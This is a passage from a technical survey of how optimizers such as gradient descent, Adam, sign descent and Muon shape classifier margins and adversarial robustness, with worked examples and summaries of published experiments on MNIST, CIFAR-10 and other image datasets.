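Muon applies momentum to the gradient of each weight matrix and then takes an approximate spectral descent step, which brings the update's singular values close to 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* states that the work of Fan and colleagues covers Muon with exact steps as well as spectral descent, so Muon with exact steps maximizes the spectral-norm margin on linear multiclass data.

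Computing singular values exactly is expensive for large matrices, so practical Muon uses Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication. It divides the averaged gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant κ, here 10⁻⁷, and then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

five times. Each application turns a singular value s into p(s), and five of them bring most singular values near 1.

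*From Spectral to Frobenius* proves that with any fixed number of iterations and any positive constant κ, Muon ends up maximizing the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. As with Adam, once the gradient is tiny compared with κ, the division no longer normalizes it. For very small s, p(s) is about 3.4445s, so five applications multiply every singular value by about 485, which makes the step a constant multiple of the gradient. At the default settings, this happens when the gradient's singular values fall well below κ/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The result also holds with momentum under the logistic loss, for sufficiently small steps.

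Removing the constant does not restore the spectral solution, because Muon's five iterations only approximate exact spectral descent. The paper's example has one training input, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Exact spectral descent weights the two entries equally, while gradient descent weights them 2 to 1. Five iterations of Muon's polynomial turn the larger singular value into 0.69 and the smaller into 1.11, so Muon weights the entries about 0.62 to 1. The distance formula then gives the robust radii.

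| Method | Diagonal weights | Radius, sum of singular values | Radius, Frobenius norm | Radius, spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact spectral descent | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| Muon's five iterations, no constant | (0.62, 1) | 2.24 | 1.90 | 1.38 |
| Gradient descent, or Muon with a constant in the limit | (2, 1) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 1.67 |

The approximation gives the least robust of the three classifiers under every attack norm in the table. Using a single training point exaggerates the problem because the gradient always has the same proportions, so the errors are always biased toward the same entry. When the gradient's singular values change during training, errors in different directions can partly cancel.

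More iterations would help, but the number has to grow during training. For a simpler cubic polynomial, the paper proves that Muon recovers the spectral margin if the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the step count. Its schedule would use 63 iterations at step 300,000. For the polynomial that Muon actually uses, the paper's proof requires the constant to change with the gradient and include a random factor.

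Batch size also matters. For a linear classifier, spectral descent with batch size 1 and no momentum is the same as normalized gradient descent. This is because the gradient from a single example is a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, and setting that value to 1 is the same as dividing the gradient by its Frobenius norm. Muon's momentum mixes gradients from many examples, so its updates don't exactly match those of normalized gradient descent.

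In spectral descent, decoupled weight decay limits the largest singular value of the weights to 1/λ. Xie and Li's theorem for normalized steepest descent without momentum holds in any norm, so if spectral descent with decay converges, it reaches a KKT point of the loss under this limit. The limit itself requires only that no step have a spectral norm above η, so it also holds for exact Muon with momentum. Muon's polynomial can produce singular values of up to 1.2, which raises the limit to about 1.2/λ.

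### What the results predict for linear robustness

The table assumes separable data and two classes. Muon's rows also assume that the inputs are matrices.

| Method | Parameter norm it favours | Attacks it resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, full batch, gradients well above the constant | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
| Adam, full batch, in the limit with a constant | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Adam, batch size 1, β₂ near 1 | Weighted ℓ2, depending on the data | Weighted ℓ2 |
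| Signum, any batch size, momentum near 1 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
| AdamW, full batch, no constant, small λ | ℓ∞, with a limit of 1/λ | ℓ1, nearly |
| Muon with exact steps, full batch | Spectral | Sum of singular values |
| Muon with a constant, in the limit | Frobenius | Frobenius |

For Adam with batch size 1, the matching attack norm is √(sum of δₖ²/Mₖ), the dual of the weighted norm above. It allows larger changes to inputs with a large Mₖ, meaning those that have large values in the training points nearest the boundary. The classifier gives these inputs less weight than the ℓ2 solution would, so changing them affects its output less.

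None of these methods favours a small ℓ1 norm, the one that protects against ℓ∞ attacks. If AdamW keeps every weight's magnitude within 1/λ, for example, an ℓ1 attack of size ε can change the score by at most ε/λ, but an ℓ∞ attack of the same size can change it by up to dε/λ, where d is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks is 3,072 times weaker.

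## Does the rule carry over to nonlinear networks?

In linear models, steepest descent maximizes a margin that equals the robust radius in the dual norm. In nonlinear networks, that margin still tends to grow, but it may not reach its maximum. It also gives only a lower bound on the robust radius, which can be much larger.

### Homogeneous networks

A two-layer ReLU network passes the input through k hidden units and adds up their weighted outputs:

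f(x) = sum over j of uⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x).

The vector wⱼ holds unit j's incoming weights, and uⱼ is its outgoing weight. The function max(0, z), called ReLU, makes the network nonlinear. Let θ be the list of all weights in both layers. Multiplying θ by c > 0 multiplies the score by c², so this network is homogeneous, like the diagonal networks discussed earlier.

The exponent of c is the network's degree, written L below. A linear classifier has degree 1. A ReLU network with L layers has degree L if it has no constant terms and no skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer. (Two-layer networks may have constants in their hidden units, because these scale along with the incoming weights.)

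The margin divides by the matching power of the norm, so that scaling the weights leaves it unchanged:

margin = smallest yᵢ f(xᵢ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ.

The "ℓ2-parameter margin" below uses ‖θ‖₂ in the denominator, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions use ‖θ‖₁ and ‖θ‖∞.

### The margin rises once the data are fitted

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that under gradient descent a smoothed ℓ2-parameter margin rises once the loss is low enough. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis and colleagues extended this to steepest flow in any norm. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with two classes, and it applies from the moment the exponential loss falls below 1, when every training point must have a positive score. They track a soft margin,

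soft margin = ln(1/loss) / ‖θ‖ᴸ,

which replaces the smallest score with ln(1/loss). For n training points the two numerators differ by at most ln(n), which stops mattering as the scores grow.

The proof compares how fast the numerator and denominator grow per unit of distance travelled, measured in the optimizer's norm. The norm ‖θ‖ grows by at most 1 per unit of distance, so ‖θ‖ᴸ has a relative growth rate of at most L/‖θ‖. As in the linear proof, ln(1/loss) rises by ‖g‖∗/loss, where g is the gradient of the loss. Write zᵢ for yᵢ f(xᵢ). By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the inner product of the weights with the gradient of zᵢ is L·zᵢ. Therefore

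‖θ‖ ‖g‖∗ ≥ −g·θ = L · sum over i of zᵢ exp(−zᵢ) ≥ L · loss · ln(1/loss).

The last step holds because every zᵢ is at least ln(1/loss). Rearranging shows that the numerator's relative growth rate is at least L/‖θ‖, so the soft margin never falls.

This result is weaker than the linear one. The linear proof compares the gradient with the best possible classifier, which works because the gradient of a linear score is the same at all weights. In a nonlinear network that gradient changes with the weights, so the nonlinear proof compares θ only with itself. It shows that the margin does not fall, but not that the margin reaches its maximum.

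Tsilivis and colleagues also describe where training can end. Every direction that the weights keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

The ICLR 2025 version proved this only for norms whose square is smooth, which left out sign descent and coordinate descent. The revised version covers every norm. A KKT point need not have the largest margin, as the diagonal networks in an earlier section showed. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the weights converge to a single direction.

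The KKT conditions relate the final weights to the training points with the smallest score yᵢ f(xᵢ). Under gradient descent, the weights must be a positive combination of the gradients of the score with respect to the weights at those points. Under sign descent, such a combination must have a zero entry for every weight whose magnitude is below the largest, and each nonzero entry must have the same sign as its weight.

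Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, used these equations to reconstruct training images from the weights of trained networks. In their main experiments, the images were clearest for networks trained with Muon and coarser for those trained with stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that real training runs can come close enough to the predicted conditions for the equations to be informative. The images from networks trained with Adam were largely unrecognizable, but this is weak evidence against the theory because the ℓ∞ conditions contain too little information to identify the training set.

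### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Steepest flow has no momentum, but Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that several practical optimizers approximate the flow closely enough late in training to reach the same kind of KKT points.

| Optimizer | Parameter norm in the margin problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | ℓ2 |
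| Signum | ℓ∞ |
| Adam without its stability constant | ℓ∞ |
| Muon on every weight matrix | Largest spectral norm of any matrix |
| Muon on the matrices, Adam on the other weights | The larger of r times the largest spectral norm and the ℓ∞ norm of the other weights |

In the last row, which matches how practitioners often use Muon, r is Adam's learning rate divided by Muon's. Raising Adam's learning rate makes the weights it trains grow faster, and the norm then penalizes them less relative to the matrices. The learning rates therefore help determine which margin the training favours.

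These results need more assumptions than the one for steepest flow:

- The score must be a smooth function of the weights. This excludes ReLU but allows its square, max(0, z)².
- The optimizer must use full-batch gradients and infinitely small steps, and Muon must compute spectral steps exactly.
- The direction of the weights must converge, and the margin in the limit must be positive.
- The learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), while the total distance it allows stays unlimited. For a two-layer network, that means faster than 1/√t.
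- Adam must have β₁ ≤ β₂, and no weight may start with a zero gradient.

The condition on the learning rate keeps the momentum average close to the current gradient. The gradient shrinks roughly like exp(−score), and the score grows like ‖θ‖ᴸ. If the learning rate shrinks fast enough, the score, and therefore the gradient, changes very little over the period the average covers. Deeper networks need the learning rate to shrink faster because their scores change more as the weights grow.

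The exclusion of ReLU matters because many networks use it. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so the gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off for a training example, and some units may keep switching. Gronich and Vardi show that their results extend to ReLU if the normalized gradients of the scores converge, which happens when every unit's on-off state eventually settles. This condition appeared to fail in their ReLU experiments. For ReLU networks, the theory covers steepest flow in any norm, but it covers momentum methods only under an assumption that may not hold.

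### Which margin grows in experiments?

The predicted pattern still appeared when Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images of handwritten digits, stopping when the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalized gradient descent ended with the largest ℓ2-parameter margin, Signum and Adam with the largest ℓ∞-parameter margins, and Muon with the largest spectral margin. This held for both ReLU and squared ReLU. The results were similar for a four-layer ReLU network that separated cats from airplanes in CIFAR-10. Signum reached a larger ℓ∞-parameter margin than Adam on both datasets, as one might expect, since it more closely resembles sign descent.

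In the MNIST runs, the direction of the weights had almost stopped changing by halfway through training, which supports the assumption that it converges. But the set-up favoured the theory, because the learning rate followed the schedule the theory requires and Adam's stability constant was 10⁻²⁰ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸.

Tsilivis and colleagues used gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent to train networks with 1,024 hidden units. The training data were 250 random points labelled by a sparse two-layer network with 64 hidden units. Each optimizer's margin, measured in its own norm, began to rise right after it had fitted the data, and ended larger than the other two optimizers' margins in that norm. Smaller starting weights led to larger final margins. On MNIST, they also tested Shampoo, which reduces to spectral descent when its running averages are turned off. It reached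 a larger spectral margin than Adam or gradient descent.

#### Adam's two phases

Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 128 hidden units on 100 images of the digits 3 and 6. After the networks had fit the images, Adam with its default stability constant of 10⁻⁸ at first raised the ℓ∞-parameter margin, as sign descent did. Later that margin began to fall and the ℓ2-parameter margin slowly rose, as theory predicts for Adam with such a constant. The change came only when the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, long after training and test accuracy had stopped changing, so an ordinary run would probably end before then.

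This agrees well with the linear calculation in the previous section. A larger constant should end the sign descent phase sooner, but in these experiments it raised the ℓ∞-parameter margin further and delayed the second phase, which is harder to explain.

#### Switching optimizers after the data are fitted

If the late growth of the margin determined how well a network generalizes, changing the optimizer after the network has fit the data should greatly affect generalization. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on the synthetic task by running gradient descent until the network classified every training point correctly, then switching to coordinate descent or sign descent. They expected coordinate descent to help and sign descent to hurt because a sparse network had generated the labels.

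Switching to coordinate descent raised test accuracy marginally, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Switching to sign descent left accuracy similar or slightly worse. The paper concludes that larger margins alone are unlikely to explain the differences in test accuracy, and that early training is important.

The experiment is not a clean test of the margin's effect. The paper reports that runs that switched to coordinate descent ended with a smaller ℓ1-parameter margin than runs that used gradient descent throughout, although coordinate descent should favour that margin. The experiment also measured standard accuracy, without attacks. Still, it gives a reason not to attribute every difference between optimizers to the margin theorem, which describes only what happens after the data are fitted.

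### From a margin in the weights to a distance between inputs

Unlike in a linear classifier, the norm of a network's weights does not directly determine how much a perturbation can change the score. For example, if we multiply a hidden unit's outgoing weight by 10 and divide its incoming weights by 10, the network computes the same function and so has the same robust radius, but its parameter norm and margin change.

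A large margin does still guarantee some robustness. Suppose an attacker adds δ to the input of a two-layer ReLU network. The input to unit j changes by wⱼ·δ. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the unit's output changes by at most |wⱼ·δ|, which is at most ‖wⱼ‖∗‖δ‖, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the attack norm. Adding over the units gives

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ S‖δ‖, where S = sum over j of |uⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖∗.

To change a prediction on the training set, an attacker has to move some score all the way to zero. Hence

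robust radius ≥ (smallest yᵢ f(xᵢ)) / S.

All that remains is to bound S by the parameter norm that each optimizer favours.

For ℓ2 attacks, the dual norm is also ℓ2. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any two numbers a and b, |uⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖₂ is at most ½(uⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖₂²). Summing over the units gives S ≤ ½‖θ‖₂².

For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ℓ1, and S = Σⱼ |uⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖₁ is at most (Σⱼ |uⱼ|)(Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖₁). These two factors add up to ‖θ‖₁, and the product of two numbers with a fixed total is largest when they are equal, so S ≤ ¼‖θ‖₁².

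**ℓ1 attacks.** The dual norm is ℓ∞. Each of the k products |uⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖∞ is at most ‖θ‖∞², so S ≤ k‖θ‖∞².

Dividing the smallest score by these bounds gives the following guarantees.

| Optimizer | Attack norm | Robust radius is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | 2 × the ℓ2-parameter margin |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ∞ | 4 × the ℓ1-parameter margin |
| Sign descent | ℓ1 | The ℓ∞-parameter margin ÷ k |

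The pairs are the same as for linear classifiers, so the rule carries over as a guarantee. The bounds also hold if the hidden units have constants, because they increase ‖θ‖ without changing S.

Muon has a similar guarantee against ℓ2 attacks. Each layer can stretch a perturbation by at most its spectral norm, so a perturbation δ changes the score of an L-layer network by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the product of the L spectral norms. That product is at most the largest spectral norm to the power L. The robust radius is therefore at least the spectral margin, at any depth.

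### Why the bounds can be loose

The sum S is computed as if every hidden unit were active and pushed the score in the attacker's favour. But many units are inactive near a given input, and others cancel out. The resulting bound is loose even for a linear classifier written as a ReLU network. The score v·x equals max(0, v·x) − max(0, −v·x), which takes two hidden units. Only one is active at a time, but S includes both, so the guaranteed radius is half the true one.

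Replacing S with a parameter norm can weaken the bound much more. If k identical units contribute to the output, the bound for ℓ∞ attacks is smaller by a further factor of k, because it multiplies each unit's outgoing weight by the incoming weights of all the others. This step leaves the bound unchanged only if a single unit contributes to the output and its incoming and outgoing weights have the same ℓ1 norm. The bound for ℓ1 attacks also has a factor of k, but the ℓ∞-parameter margin may offset it by growing with the width, since the score is a sum over k units.

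A larger margin can even go with a smaller robust radius. Suppose there are 100 inputs and 32 training points, and point i has the value 10 in input i and 0 everywhere else. The first 16 points have label +1 and the other 16 have label −1. A network with two hidden units can classify them by comparing sums:

f(x) = max(0, 0.1 · (x₁ + … + x₁₆)) − max(0, 0.1 · (x₁₇ + … + x₃₂)).

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give a construction that uses one hidden unit per training point instead. On these data, it becomes

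f(x) = sum over i of yᵢ · max(0, 0.2xᵢ − 1).

Both networks give every training point a score of +1 or −1, matching its label. To compare their margins fairly, we can rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same ℓ2 norm, which gives the largest margin possible without changing the function.

| Network | ℓ2-parameter margin | Guaranteed radius, ℓ2 attacks | True radius, ℓ2 attacks |
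|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden units | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| One hidden unit per training point | 0.015 | 0.03 | 5 |

The two-unit network has a margin about 40 times larger, but the larger network is almost three times as robust. The two-unit network adds up its 32 relevant inputs, so an attacker can defeat it by changing each one by about 0.31. In the larger network, a unit responds only when its input exceeds 5, so small changes spread over many inputs have no effect. The attacker has to lower the one large input from 10 to 5.

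The gap grows with the dimension. With 10,000 inputs and 3,200 points built the same way, each with a single value of 100, the two-unit network's radius is still 1.77, while the other network's rises to 50.

The bounds therefore can't rank optimizers. To prove that one optimizer gives a more robust network than another, we need a lower bound on the first network's radius that exceeds an upper bound on the second's, and the margins give only lower bounds.

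### What gradient descent does to the input distance

The conflict between margin and robustness does occur under gradient flow. Vardi and colleagues proved that, on nearly orthogonal training data, gradient flow leads to two-layer ReLU networks that small ℓ2 perturbations can fool at every training point, even though much more robust networks exist. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for test points drawn from well-separated clusters.

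The outcome depends on details such as the activation function. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a contrasting result by Min and Vidal, in which gradient flow finds robust shallow networks on clustered data when a polynomial version of ReLU replaces the usual one.

Even when the limit is as robust as possible, gradient descent can take very long to approach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied one of the smallest possible examples, with a single input, training points at −1 and +1, and the network

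f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The most robust boundary is at 0, at a distance of 1 from both points, and gradient descent does converge to it. Once each unit responds only to its own training point, the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln(t). Unless that constant is zero, the robust radius approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/ln(t), the same slow rate as the margin of a linear classifier under plain gradient descent. A nonlinear network could in principle converge faster, because its boundary can move without a large change in the weights, but the network in this example does not.

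## What happens to robustness when only the optimizer changes in ordinary training?

The theoretical bounds for nonlinear networks can't rank optimizers, so researchers have to train the same network on the same data with different optimizers and then attack the trained networks. Most of these experiments compare stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches, with adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient, and Adagrad divides each step by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients.

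### A problem built to defeat adaptive methods

In 2017 Ashia Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem that gradient descent solves but adaptive methods get badly wrong. In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Khoury (2020) worked out how well the two solutions withstand attacks.

Each data point consists of these inputs:

- The first input equals the label, +1 or −1.
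- The second and third inputs always equal 1.
- Every point also has its own private inputs, which are zero for all other points. A positive point has a single private 1, and a negative point has five.

Only the first input is useful on new data. The private inputs can help to fit the training set, but they never appear again.

Training starts from zero and minimizes the squared loss, and more than half of the training points are positive. Sign descent illustrates how an adaptive method behaves here. Before scaling by the step size, its first step sets the weights on the first three inputs to +1 and the weight on each private input to the label of its point. With these weights, a positive training point scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and a negative one scores −1 + 1 + 1 − 5 = −4. Since this direction fits every point equally well, the signs of the slopes stay the same until the fit is exact. Wilson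 and colleagues showed that Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad also end in this direction.

A new point's private inputs have no weight, so the adaptive solution's score is proportional to 3 if the true label is positive and to 1 if it is negative. Both scores are positive, so the adaptive solution labels every new point positive. Gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which puts most of its weight on the first input and labels every new point correctly.

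The distance formula gives the perturbation needed to change the label of a new positive point when the training set has 60 positive and 40 negative points. The last row shows the ideal classifier, which uses only the first input.

| Classifier | New negative points | Distance, ℓ∞ | Distance, ℓ2 | Distance, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive methods | All wrong | 0.011 | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| Gradient descent | All correct | 0.26 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
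| First input only | All correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The adaptive solution has 263 weights of equal size, and an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of them. As the training set grows, its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances shrink to zero, while those of gradient descent approach 1/4 and 1. (Khoury's printed formula for the adaptive ℓ2 distance treats the five private inputs of a negative point as one, but the corrected distance, 3/√263 in this example, shrinks at the same rate.)

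The adaptive solution has a small ℓ∞ norm, so by the linear rule it should resist ℓ1 attacks, which Khoury did not analyze. In the last column, it withstands an ℓ1 perturbation about three times as large as gradient descent's solution does, but only on the positive points, because it misclassifies every negative one. Khoury finds the ℓ∞ result surprising because one might expect a solution with a small ℓ∞ norm to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

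The third classifier also fits the linear theory. The loss is steepest with respect to the first input's weight throughout training, so coordinate descent would change only that weight and reach the classifier with the best ℓ∞ distance.

### Khoury's experiments

Khoury then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. Khoury attacked the networks using many small gradient steps from several random starting points, and also with a method that uses no gradients. Each network's score is its robust accuracy averaged over all perturbation sizes from zero to a fixed maximum, so a perfect score is 1.

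| Data and attack norm | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

With ordinary training, non-adaptive methods came first in only two of the four comparisons. The only difference that Khoury considers notable favours RMSProp, an adaptive method, whose network kept 22% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2 on MNIST, while the Adam network kept 7%. Khoury's conclusion in the abstract that non-adaptive methods "consistently produce more robust models" depends on the adversarially trained networks.

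These numbers are also too noisy to support a ranking. The paper's model counts imply one final network for each combination of optimizer, dataset and attack norm, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, adding momentum to SGD changed the score by 0.04, more than the gap between SGD with momentum and any adaptive method.

### SGD against Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets

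*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) is the largest of these comparisons and has a clearer result. Ma, Pan and Farahmand trained networks on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a version of ResNet-18 for the other five. Each run lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data. For each optimizer, they tried a wide range of learning rates, kept the one with the best validation accuracy, and averaged the results over three runs.

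Standard accuracy hardly depended on the optimizer. On CIFAR-10 it was 90.2% for SGD, 90.7% for Adam and 90.5% for RMSProp. SGD had the lowest standard accuracy on six of the seven datasets, usually by about a percentage point or less. The largest gap was on Caltech101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object, where SGD reached 70.8% and RMSProp 73.8%.

The gaps were much wider on perturbed images. Ma and colleagues tested each network with Gaussian noise and with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks from Croce and Hein's 2020 ensemble of strong attacks. They averaged the three accuracies into one score. The last three columns below break down SGD's lead over Adam, in percentage points.

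| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp | Lead on noise | Lead on ℓ2 attacks | Lead on ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% | 6.3 | 11.7 | 19.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 78.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% | 5.4 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% | 10.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% | 18.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
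| Caltech101 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 39.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Imagenette (10 ImageNet classes) | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% | 13.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

SGD leads in every row, but the average mixes random noise with deliberate attacks. On Caltech101, SGD leads Adam by 16 points overall, and almost all of that lead comes from noise. On the same dataset, RMSProp trails SGD by only 5 points on noise but by 21 on ℓ2 attacks and 28 on ℓ∞ attacks. Networks trained with Adam and RMSProp can therefore fail in different ways, even though both methods resemble sign descent.

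For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, the table uses top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest scores. This makes the networks look more robust, because the attacks are designed only to change the top label. On Caltech101, under an ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255, SGD has 52% top-5 accuracy but only 5% top-1 accuracy.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the gap depended on the set-up. Adding momentum to SGD barely changed its robustness. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, widened SGD's lead over Adam on CIFAR-10 from 3 to 11 points under the smallest ℓ∞ attack. On spoken words instead of images, SGD and Adam both had about 85% accuracy without an attack, but the smallest ℓ2 attack reduced SGD to 70% and Adam to 61%.

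### Attack sizes

These comparisons use small attacks. For CIFAR-10, the averages are taken over an ℓ∞ attack of size 1/255 and an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1, while the usual limits are 8/255 and 0.5. At an ℓ∞ size of 4/255, half the usual limit, accuracy falls to 0.9% for networks trained with SGD, 0.2% with Adam and 0.3% with RMSProp. SGD makes an ordinarily trained network somewhat harder to attack than Adam or RMSProp does, but not robust by the usual standard.

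Ma and colleagues also chose the perturbation sizes to give accuracy gaps in a similar range on every dataset. This makes their plot easier to read, but the size of the lead in any one row partly reflects the choice of attack. They report three sizes of each perturbation, and SGD leads in most of these tests. The exceptions are small and occur at the weakest perturbations. For example, under the weakest noise on MNIST, Adam has 98.9% accuracy and SGD has 98.6%.

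### Frequencies that the training data leave open

Networks with the same standard accuracy can react very differently to small changes in an image. Ma and colleagues trace the difference to parts of an image that a classifier doesn't need. They use the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth gradients of brightness to fine checkerboards. Natural images have most of their energy in the smooth, low-frequency patterns.

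To find out how much of this information matters, they removed patterns from the training images and tested the resulting networks on unaltered images. In one version they removed the patterns with the least energy in each image, and in another they removed those with the highest frequencies. Test accuracy stayed high even when they removed more than half of the patterns.

A network can therefore fit the training data without using these patterns, and the training loss does little to determine how it responds to them. Ma and colleagues argue that the optimizer determines the response instead. They divided the frequencies into ten bands of equal size and added noise to one band of the test images at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced the accuracy of networks trained with SGD, Adam and RMSProp by similar amounts. As the noise moved to higher bands, its effect on the SGD networks quickly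 faded, while the Adam and RMSProp networks remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were most vulnerable to noise in the upper-middle bands.

This experiment shows where the extra sensitivity lies, but not how an optimizer produces it. To study how, Ma and colleagues used a linear model small enough to follow step by step.

### How sign descent puts weight on an unused direction

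The model has three inputs, like three neighbouring pixels. Any input is a mixture of three patterns: constant (1, 1, 1), slope (1, 0, −1) and zigzag (1, −2, 1), each scaled to length 1. The training data contain only the constant and slope patterns, and the constant pattern is stronger. The target is 5 times the amount of the constant pattern plus 10 times the amount of the slope pattern. The model's weight on the zigzag pattern has no effect on the training loss, but if that weight isn't zero, an attacker can change the output by adding a zigzag to the input.

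Gradient descent never changes the zigzag weight, because its steps are combinations of training inputs and no training input contains a zigzag. A large random starting weight would therefore stay large and hurt robustness under gradient descent too.

Sign descent behaves differently because it takes signs pixel by pixel. Starting near zero, its steps go through two phases:

1. At first the constant pattern dominates the gradient and all three pixel weights need to rise. The step is proportional to (1, 1, 1), which contains no zigzag.
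2. Once the constant pattern is partly fitted, the slope pattern dominates. The third pixel's weight now has to fall, so the step becomes proportional to (1, 1, −1). The inner product of this vector with (1, −2, 1) is −2, so every such step also changes the zigzag weight.

The second phase lasts until the model fits the constant pattern. After that, the steps along the zigzag alternate in sign and roughly cancel. The accumulated weight stays because removing it would not lower the training loss. In Ma and colleagues' example, the zigzag weight starts at 0.02, and following the steps by hand gives a final value of about −4.3.

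For a model that fits its targets exactly, the worst-case squared error is proportional to the square of the weights' norm, measured in the dual of the attack norm. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, the worst-case error under ℓ2 attacks was 1.146 times as large for sign descent as for gradient descent. Calculating this ratio by hand gives 1.149.

They considered only ℓ2 attacks, but the same weights let us compute the other two cases.

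| Optimizer | Pixel weights | ℓ1 norm (for ℓ∞ attacks) | ℓ2 norm (for ℓ2 attacks) | ℓ∞ norm (for ℓ1 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (9.97, 2.87, −4.18) | 17.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| Sign descent | (8.20, 6.41, −5.95) | 20.6 | 12.0 | 8.2 |

Sign descent's worst-case error is about 46% higher than gradient descent's under ℓ∞ attacks, but about 32% lower under ℓ1 attacks. The zigzag weight makes the three pixel weights more equal in size, so an ℓ1 attacker has a less sensitive pixel to target. As the linear theory predicts, this weight helps against ℓ1 attacks, even though it looks like a flaw under ℓ2 attacks.

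The example also depends on the unused direction being spread over several pixels. If the unused input were a single pixel that is always blank, the gradient for its weight would be zero, and sign descent would leave that weight unchanged, as gradient descent does. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so unused directions usually involve many pixels.

### Do these results support the norm-matching rule?

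In linear models, sign-like optimizers such as Adam do best against ℓ1 attacks. Neither Khoury nor Ma and colleagues ran an ℓ1 attack on their networks, so neither tested the case in which Adam should do best.

SGD's lead under ℓ2 attacks agrees with the rule, since gradient descent is the matching optimizer. Its lead under ℓ∞ attacks is also compatible with the rule, because sign descent can produce weights with a much larger ℓ1 norm than gradient descent does, as in the three-pixel example. The noise results also fit, because random noise changes a linear score by an amount proportional to the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

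But the simpler hypothesis that SGD finds networks less sensitive to every kind of change explains all of this equally well. Tests with ℓ1 attacks could help distinguish the two explanations. Norm matching predicts that Adam's networks would resist these attacks better than SGD's, and that result would be good evidence for norm matching in deep networks. If SGD's networks were again more robust, the linear rule would be a poor guide to these networks, and the simpler hypothesis would be more plausible.

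#### Tuning and weight decay

Ma and colleagues selected learning rates by standard accuracy, so their results describe the robustness someone gets by tuning a network in the usual way. Khoury selected them by robustness, which comes closer to measuring how robust a network each optimizer can produce, and found adaptive methods more robust in half of the comparisons. The studies also differ in their training lengths and attacks, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to tuning. Still, it's quite possible that part of SGD's lead comes from using the learning rate that gives the best validation accuracy. Reporting robustness at every learning rate in the sweep would help to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the learning rate selection.

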